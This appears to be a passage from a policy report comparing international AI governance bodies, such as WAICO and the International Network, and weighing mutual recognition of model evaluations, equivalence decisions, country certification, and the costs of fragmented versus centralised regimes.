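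The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese initiative. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Russian analyst Anna Sytnik gives the most detailed account of its powers in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), citing the text of the agreement published by Russia's foreign ministry.

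| | International Network | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | 29 founding signatories in July 2026, and 38 by 12 August |
| Legal form | Cooperation between governments, without a treaty | A treaty organisation with a council and a secretariat |
| How it decides | Members agree on joint texts | One vote each, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority |
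| Testing | Develops shared methods and issues guidance | No role in Sytnik's account |
| Technical standards | Its guidance can inform them, but has no legal force | Intends to help align rules and technical standards |
| Disputes | No formal procedure | Consultation, without compulsory arbitration |

The Network has less legal authority than WAICO but does more technical work. It cannot make a member change its law or accept another country's test results, but it has produced guidance on running benchmarks. WAICO has a treaty and a voting rule but no permanent body of independent experts, which it would need to write a credible test for frontier models. It could borrow experts from its members, but China has many of them and would probably end up writing the tests.

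If all 38 founders voted, a WAICO decision without consensus would need 26 votes. China has one vote, like every other member, but Sytnik points out that equal votes do not mean equal influence over what goes to a vote. The secretariat will be in Shanghai, and the agreement neither limits one donor's share of the budget nor requires a public register of contributions. The agreement covers only civilian AI, so WAICO is unlikely to handle the classified tests that governments find hardest to share.

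WAICO may not legally exist yet, and many of its founders have not ratified the agreement. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, and three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running (Yicai, 2026). Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its diplomats to notify China, according to Tatar-inform. The Russian site Klerk.ru says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two.

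### Who belongs to both sides

No G7 or EU country signed the agreement to establish Waico, a global AI co-operation body, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the July signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela, as well as ten African and 12 Asian countries. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

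As the Network's only African member, Kenya would be a natural link between the groups, but neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne names it among WAICO's founders, and its membership in both groups is unconfirmed. Singapore is considering an invitation to join WAICO, according to Sytnik.

Other countries have ties to both sides. Serbia signed the WAICO agreement but must also adopt European standards as a member of CEN. Brazil and Indonesia signed too. Both are among the five countries that need American licences for advanced chips under the November rule, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

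Kazakhstan may be the first country to face a choice between the American and Chinese groups. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, and the following month it signed the WAICO agreement. WAICO's rules allow this, but Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining a rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition. The warning is only a draft, and acting on it could push Kazakhstan closer to China.

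### The UN and the G20

The United Nations includes nearly every country but is the least involved in testing. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026. Governments can use the Dialogue to compare their approaches, but it cannot test a model, set a compute threshold or approve an auditor. A UN scientific panel of 40 experts reviews existing research and could help governments understand why published test results differ, but it does not run tests and has no right to see unpublished results.

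Nair (2026), in *Three Incompatible AI Governance Models Now Have Multilateral Endorsement*, reports that a G20 ministerial meeting under the American presidency endorsed the "Carolina Principles", which favour existing rules for each sector over broad new regulation. The outlet labels Nair a "Forkast mind", apparently an AI writer, so this is a weak source. Nair mentions no common test, compute threshold or audit, and presents the principles as one of three incompatible systems, but a preference for sector rules leaves each government free to decide what evidence it accepts.

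### Rival rules or shared texts

The new alliances may harden into rival regimes. Their memberships barely overlap, the United States is considering whether to penalise countries that join both, and WAICO intends to work on technical standards. The Business Times piece argues that WAICO does not need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. If China trains officials, supplies the models and provides the standards in the local language, a country could end up inside a Chinese regime without voting to join one. The dispute over genetically modified crops split other countries in a similar way.

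Shared standards could instead keep the regimes compatible. Members of both alliances can take part in ISO, and 34 European countries adopted the data-quality standard from a Chinese-led project without changes. Companies that sell in many markets also have reason to want common rules. Huawei's vice-president for standardisation told a forum in Shanghai that the company would like governance requirements to be the same worldwide.

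One weakness of using ISO and IEC standards to connect different regimes is that the two bodies depend partly on selling them. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public had a right to free access to certain standards cited in EU law, and ISO and IEC then took the Commission to court over access to their texts. If the EU had to provide free access to every standard it cited, the two bodies might become less willing to let it use their work, and European committees would then have to write more standards of their own.

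So far the evidence supports the optimistic reading for data and management standards, but there is little evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. WAICO is too new to have written a rival test, and ISO's shared standards have not led any government to accept another's finding that a frontier model is safe. Both sides can agree on how to label data without giving up control over which models they allow.

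The pessimistic reading would be more plausible if WAICO issued its own certificate for AI models and members began to require it, especially if the certificate differed from an ISO standard on the same subject. It would also be more plausible if Washington expelled Kazakhstan from Pax Silica. SC 42's ballots might provide an earlier sign, because blocking a standard takes far fewer votes than passing one. If either WAICO's members or the Network's members regularly voted against projects led by the other group, new standards would start to fail even though both groups still attended the same meetings.

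Singapore's proposal is a test of the optimistic reading. American and Chinese votes for a detailed testing standard would be encouraging, but both governments could ignore the standard afterwards. It would be much more significant if a European or Chinese regulator accepted a report that a laboratory from the other side had produced under the standard.

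## Ways to connect separate regimes, and what separation costs

A regulator can use a foreign report without accepting its conclusion. Several arrangements lie between ignoring the report and being bound by it, and each requires the regulator to give up a little more control than the last.

Suppose an independent evaluator in California spends 30 working days testing our developer's model for hacking skill: 4 on planning, 12 on elicitation, 5 on the final runs, 6 on reading transcripts and checking the grading, and 3 on writing up. The model solves 41% of the tasks on an average attempt and 68% at least once in five attempts. The developer sends the report to the AI Office in Brussels, which would otherwise want an evaluation of the same length.

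| Scheme | What crosses the border | What Brussels still decides | Days repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table matching one rule's terms to another's | A guide to the other side's vocabulary | Everything | 28 |
| Shared reporting format | A report in a familiar form | Whether to believe it | 25 |
| Shared evidence, separate judgement | Tasks, prompts, logs and transcripts | What the evidence means | 9 |
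| Mutual recognition of laboratories | A result from an approved laboratory | Its own rules, and what follows from a result | None |
| Equivalence decision | A finding that the developer met Californian rules | Whether those rules are still good enough | None |
| One certificate for all | A certificate valid everywhere | Its vote in the body that issues it | None |

The day counts are invented, and they leave out any test that Brussels requires and California does not.

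### A table of terms and a common form

A matching table, often called a crosswalk, lists each requirement in one regime beside its nearest counterpart in the other. Neither government has to change a rule. The table would show the AI Office that the Californian report is relevant to what the EU's code of practice calls cyber offence, which might save two days of planning.

A table that matches terms across regimes can mislead when the terms only partly overlap. California's SB 53 treats a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and the damage is very large. The European code also covers models that help human attackers. Putting the two on one row would suggest that the Californian test covers the whole European category, when it covers only part of it. The code's category of harmful manipulation has no Californian counterpart.

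A shared reporting format goes further by specifying what every report must contain. The AI Office would see both the 41% and the 68%, along with the harness and the number of attempts, so nobody could mistake one score for the other. The developer would also save the three days it takes to write a second report. But the AI Office would still run the test again, because a complete report can contain false or flattering numbers.

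In the most developed proposal of this kind, Wasi and colleagues want every AI system to carry a "risk manifest", a file that software can read and check. It would record the system's identity, purpose, training data, performance, energy use and known weaknesses. One section would classify the system under European and American frameworks, so the manifest would include a small crosswalk between them.

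The design suits ordinary products better than frontier models. The paper's example is a hospital triage tool, and the required metrics cover bias, energy and the origin of data. A model's hacking ability would have to go into a general safety field, where two developers could describe it quite differently. The energy section is more promising because a compute ledger needs much the same information. A distilled model's manifest would link to its teacher's, and developers could add the energy spent on experiments and discarded runs.

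Wasi and colleagues note that a digital signature can show that nobody altered a figure after signing, but not that the developer chose a fair set of test questions. They would let independent auditors rerun the evaluation on the same data. This is sensible, but it means the manifest saves much less work whenever the reader distrusts its author.

The authors also reply to two broader objections. Critics say that standards go out of date before anyone adopts them, so the authors would keep a stable core, revise it every few years, and let particular industries add modules in between. Critics also say that standards favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork, but the authors think separate regimes hurt small ones more. That is convincing for a small company that sells in five countries, but one that sells only at home would have more paperwork and save nothing.

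Starting would not require a treaty. The paper cites the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, which spread because US federal buyers began to require it.

### Sharing the evidence but not the verdict

In the table, the AI Office saves the most time when California sends the evidence behind the report. The office could then read the transcripts itself, repeat a fifth of the final runs and use the Californian evaluator's prompts instead of spending 12 days finding its own. Including two days of planning, the work would take nine days instead of 25.

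The EU's AI Office would still make its own judgement. The developer's safety plan might call for action only when the model solves 75% of the tasks, while the AI Office might consider 68% worrying enough to ask for stronger safeguards. Both could rely on the same file, much as the IAEA and Euratom rely on the same inspections.

The scheme fails when secrecy prevents the evidence from being shared abroad, or when EU regulators suspect that the evaluator has edited the logs. It also needs more expert reviewers than a small office may have.

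### Article 39 and foreign laboratories

Under mutual recognition of laboratories, the AI Office would accept a Californian laboratory's test of the model, provided the laboratory applied European rules. Each side would keep its own requirements, so our evaluator would still have to add a test of how much the model helps human attackers.

The EU's AI Act already provides one way to connect its regime with others. According to the European Commission's *Article 39*, assessment bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of notified bodies, the outside organisations that EU members approve to check products. The foreign body must meet the same requirements as a European one or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should actively pursue such agreements.

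Article 39 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, and general-purpose models have a separate chapter. Our evaluator's report would therefore not benefit from it, even if the United States and the European Union signed an agreement.

Even among high-risk systems, Article 39 matters only where the law calls for a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who needs one, in the version that applied before this year's Digital Omnibus amended it:

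| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, where the provider fully applies a harmonised standard or common specification | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, where no such text exists or the provider applies only part of it | A notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where the procedure calls for a notified body | A public supervisory authority |
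| Other listed uses, such as recruitment and education | The provider itself |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever those rules require |

The provider itself assesses our developer's recruitment software, so a Californian laboratory has no role there either. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies. Foreign laboratories could help with any shortage.

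Agreements of this kind can take a long time to work. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998 that covered, among other things, inspections of medicine factories, but American regulators didn't finish recognising the inspectorates of all EU members until 2019. They had to assess each country's inspectors separately, even though both sides had decades of experience in the field.

Part of the system needed for AI already exists, because accreditation bodies in many countries recognise each other's work through two international arrangements, IAF and ILAC. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that scores countries on AI oversight, counts membership of either as a sign of readiness for cross-border work. Membership is a weak sign for frontier models, because a country can belong by being good at accrediting chemistry laboratories, even if it has no laboratory that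 can test an AI agent. Recognition also tends not to cover the deeper tests, as the Common Criteria showed.

### Accepting another government's rules

In an equivalence decision, the EU would accept that a developer who meets California's requirements has also met its own. The developer's report would need no changes or extra tests. The AI Office would concede much more than it does by recognising a laboratory, because California would also decide what developers must test.

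Brussels could still withdraw the decision, and European courts could overturn it. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down decisions that let companies send personal data freely to the United States, because it found American protections inadequate. Companies that relied on those decisions had to find another legal basis at short notice.

Recognizing California's SB 53 as equivalent to European rules would be risky for the AI Office, because the law lets developers write their own safety plans and Congress might override it. A narrow decision would be safer, such as accepting a Californian incident report as meeting the European duty to report the same event. There is even less room for equivalence with China, because its rules on political content have no European counterpart.

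Under a single certificate, one body would test each model and every member would have to admit any model that passed. Members would lose even the power to withdraw. This option saves the most work but carries the greatest risk, because a model passed by mistake would be admitted everywhere. No government has offered to give up that much control over frontier models.

### Certifying countries instead of models

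*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions. The organization would check whether a country's rules and oversight meet international standards, and leave the country to regulate its own companies. This would give countries common rules without requiring one body to test every model.

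Members would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also restrict chip exports to those places. Under this scheme, the AI Office would check whether the United States was certified before it assessed our developer. If it was, the Office could presume that someone competent had supervised the Californian test.

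*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering already monitor whether countries adopt good rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them. Countries can back up this monitoring by restricting market access. In 2021, for example, American regulators found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the authority regained its rating in 2023. The restriction applied to every Mexican airline, however careful, so they all had a reason to press their government for better oversight.

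A ban on importing goods made with uncertified AI models would be hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell from a shipment whether an engineer used such a model to design, say, one valve in a car. Governments could make importers vouch for their suppliers, as they do under bans on goods made with forced labour. That would catch a company that openly builds its products around an uncertified model, but it probably wouldn't detect the use of one to design a single valve.

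A harder problem is enforcing the scheme against powerful countries. The EU exports so much to the United States that it would be very reluctant to start a trade war over a missing AI certificate. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, found serious gaps in American rules on company ownership in 2016 but did not put the United States on its list of countries under increased monitoring. The scheme would still stop small countries from becoming havens for careless developers, and could offer them access to technology and help with writing rules, but the leading developers are in the two countries that would be hardest to discipline. Two of the report's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would have had some interest in a scheme that inspects governments rather than companies.

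### What separation costs

Supporters of connecting regimes often promise large economic gains. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* that interoperable frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11–44% a year, citing APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies.

APEC's *Economic Impact of Adopting Digital Trade Rules* (2023), prepared by a consultancy, covers the effects of 13 kinds of provision in trade agreements on digital trade. These include rules on electronic invoices, privacy and spam, but none on AI, so the report's figures don't measure the effects of AI rules. For each provision with a statistically significant effect, the consultants added up the extra digital trade over the next two or three years and divided it by the trade in the year the provision took effect. Privacy provisions had the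 lowest figure, 11.2% over two years. In the report's example, a provision on electronic invoices adds $40 million over three years to trade worth $100 million, or about $13 million a year.

The same study contains a much smaller estimate. When the consultants looked at all the provisions together and allowed for the effect of simply having a trade agreement, each extra provision increased trade in digitally delivered services by 2.3%. They found no significant overall effect on goods and services ordered online. Altogether, provisions adopted between 2000 and 2018 added about 2.9%, or $40 billion, to trade in digitally delivered services in 2018.

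There are good reasons to trust the smaller estimate more. The 11–44% range leaves out provisions that had no significant effect. Trade agreements also tend to introduce several provisions at once, so a figure for one may include some of the effect of the others, and the consultants did not model how they interact. They checked whether trade was causing the provisions, rather than the reverse, only for the combined result. Faveri and colleagues quoted APEC's wording accurately in their longer report later in 2025, though they used it to support aligning AI rules. At most, the study suggests that common formats and basic legal protections help digital trade a little.

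When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, for a total of 5–9% of the system's value. These were the Commission's forecasts for its own proposal, and they cover only one regime. The cost of separation is whatever a second regime adds. At the same rates, a supplier would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 if the second authority accepted its documents and repeated only the verification, or another €9,000 to €14,500 if it accepted nothing.

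Such costs weigh more on small companies because much of the work is the same however many customers a product has. A bill of €14,500 is 8.5% of revenue for a company that sells one system at €170,000, and less than 0.1% for a company that sells the same system to 100 customers. Faveri and colleagues draw a parallel with mobile phones. They say the split between the GSM and CDMA standards protected large companies such as Nokia and Qualcomm from smaller handset makers that could not support both, but they do not measure the effect.

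For a frontier developer, delay would cost far more than paperwork. In the earlier example, each month without a European launch cost the developer €60 million. If it waited thirty working days, or about six weeks, for the AI Office to repeat the whole evaluation, it would lose roughly €80 million. With shared evidence and nine days of checking, it would lose about €25 million. If the AI Office tested the model at the same time as the Californian evaluator, the extra delay could fall to almost nothing, even without recognition. Regulators could therefore remove much of the cost of separation by getting access to the model earlier.

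### The case for one regime

The strongest argument for a single regime is that separate authorities can miss both models and incidents. Each applies its own criteria for which models to oversee, so a model can escape oversight entirely, and each hears mainly about incidents in its own territory. A single body could see the whole record, warn everyone at once and spare developers repeated tests.

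*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws evidence from the history of other international regimes. It uses "fragmentation" to mean a patchwork of international organisations, which differs slightly from regulators refusing each other's evidence but causes many of the same problems. Its best example of a gap is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The protocol encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty was promoting what climate negotiators wanted to reduce. Governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons only decades later.

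Separate bodies also cost more to attend. A large country can send experts to every meeting, while a small one has to choose, and campaigning groups may be unable to attend at all. Powerful governments can also move a dispute to whichever body suits them. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries moved intellectual property out of a UN trade body and eventually into the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries.

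An established central body can be very influential. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls for an international organisation with similar strength in AI. It would begin as a forum for debate and could grow into a regulator with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions.

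### The case for several

Large institutions are slow to build. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A frontier model may have several successors in a tenth of those 91 months. Agreement on AI is also harder because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments do.

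A central body may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A similar trade-off is beginning to appear in AI governance, where the International Network has ten members and detailed guidance on testing, while WAICO has far more signatories and no role in testing.

If a single institution fails, everything it covers fails with it. A weak institution can also block better ones by taking their place. Lobbyists would have only one target, although Cihon and colleagues add that powerful companies can afford to lobby many bodies and small groups cannot. Lancieri and colleagues warn that governments might harmonise on the terms companies want. One regime with lax rules could leave people worse off than several regimes of mixed quality.

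Separate regimes also allow experiments. Illinois requires audits and California approves auditors, and researchers will be able to compare the results in a few years. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes going further by letting private bodies compete to certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models, but a body could revoke that protection if a developer broke its rules. The risk is that developers would choose the most lenient body and strict ones would lose customers.

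The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* presents incompatible national rules as a settled fact that companies should learn to work with. It predicts that the governance that matters will develop where people use AI, in banks, laboratories, hospitals and city governments. This is persuasive for those uses, because a bank regulator knows more about lending than a global AI body would. It is much less persuasive for frontier risks, because a hospital that can check whether a model reads scans correctly has no way to find out whether the same model can break into a power grid.

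### Which functions to share

People who favor separate regimes and people who favor connecting them are often talking about different tasks, testing models and sharing the results. Suppose three authorities test models independently, and each misses 10% of dangerous ones. All three will miss the same dangerous model only once in 1,000 cases, which is a strong argument for having several testers. But if they don't share their findings, people in each place still face a 10% risk that their own authority misses a dangerous model. Separate testing therefore protects people much better when the authorities share a warning system. It also produces more false alarms. If each authority wrongly flags 5% of safe models, about 14% of safe models will be flagged by at least one.

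The case for a single system is strongest for warnings, because a government can receive a warning without agreeing about what to do, and any country left out is a gap. Reporting formats and compute ledgers also benefit from being shared, since regimes can use the same form and still decide separately who must fill it in. Both need frequent revision, which favours a small technical group over a treaty body.

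It is better to keep test methods varied, so that one mistake doesn't affect every test, provided the testers exchange their logs. The adapter result is a reason for some caution, because good conversion between methods can prolong a wasteful split. The split wastes less when the variety catches errors.

Local law is best placed to settle questions about discrimination, political content and how hospitals and employers may use a model, because the answers depend on values that governments do not share, and one country's rules do little harm to its neighbours. Deciding how dangerous a model can be and still be released is different, at least for open weights, because the most lenient government in effect decides for all the others. A common minimum standard would be more useful for this decision than for almost any other, but the only detailed plan for enforcing one depends on trade bans that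 few governments would dare to impose on the United States or China.
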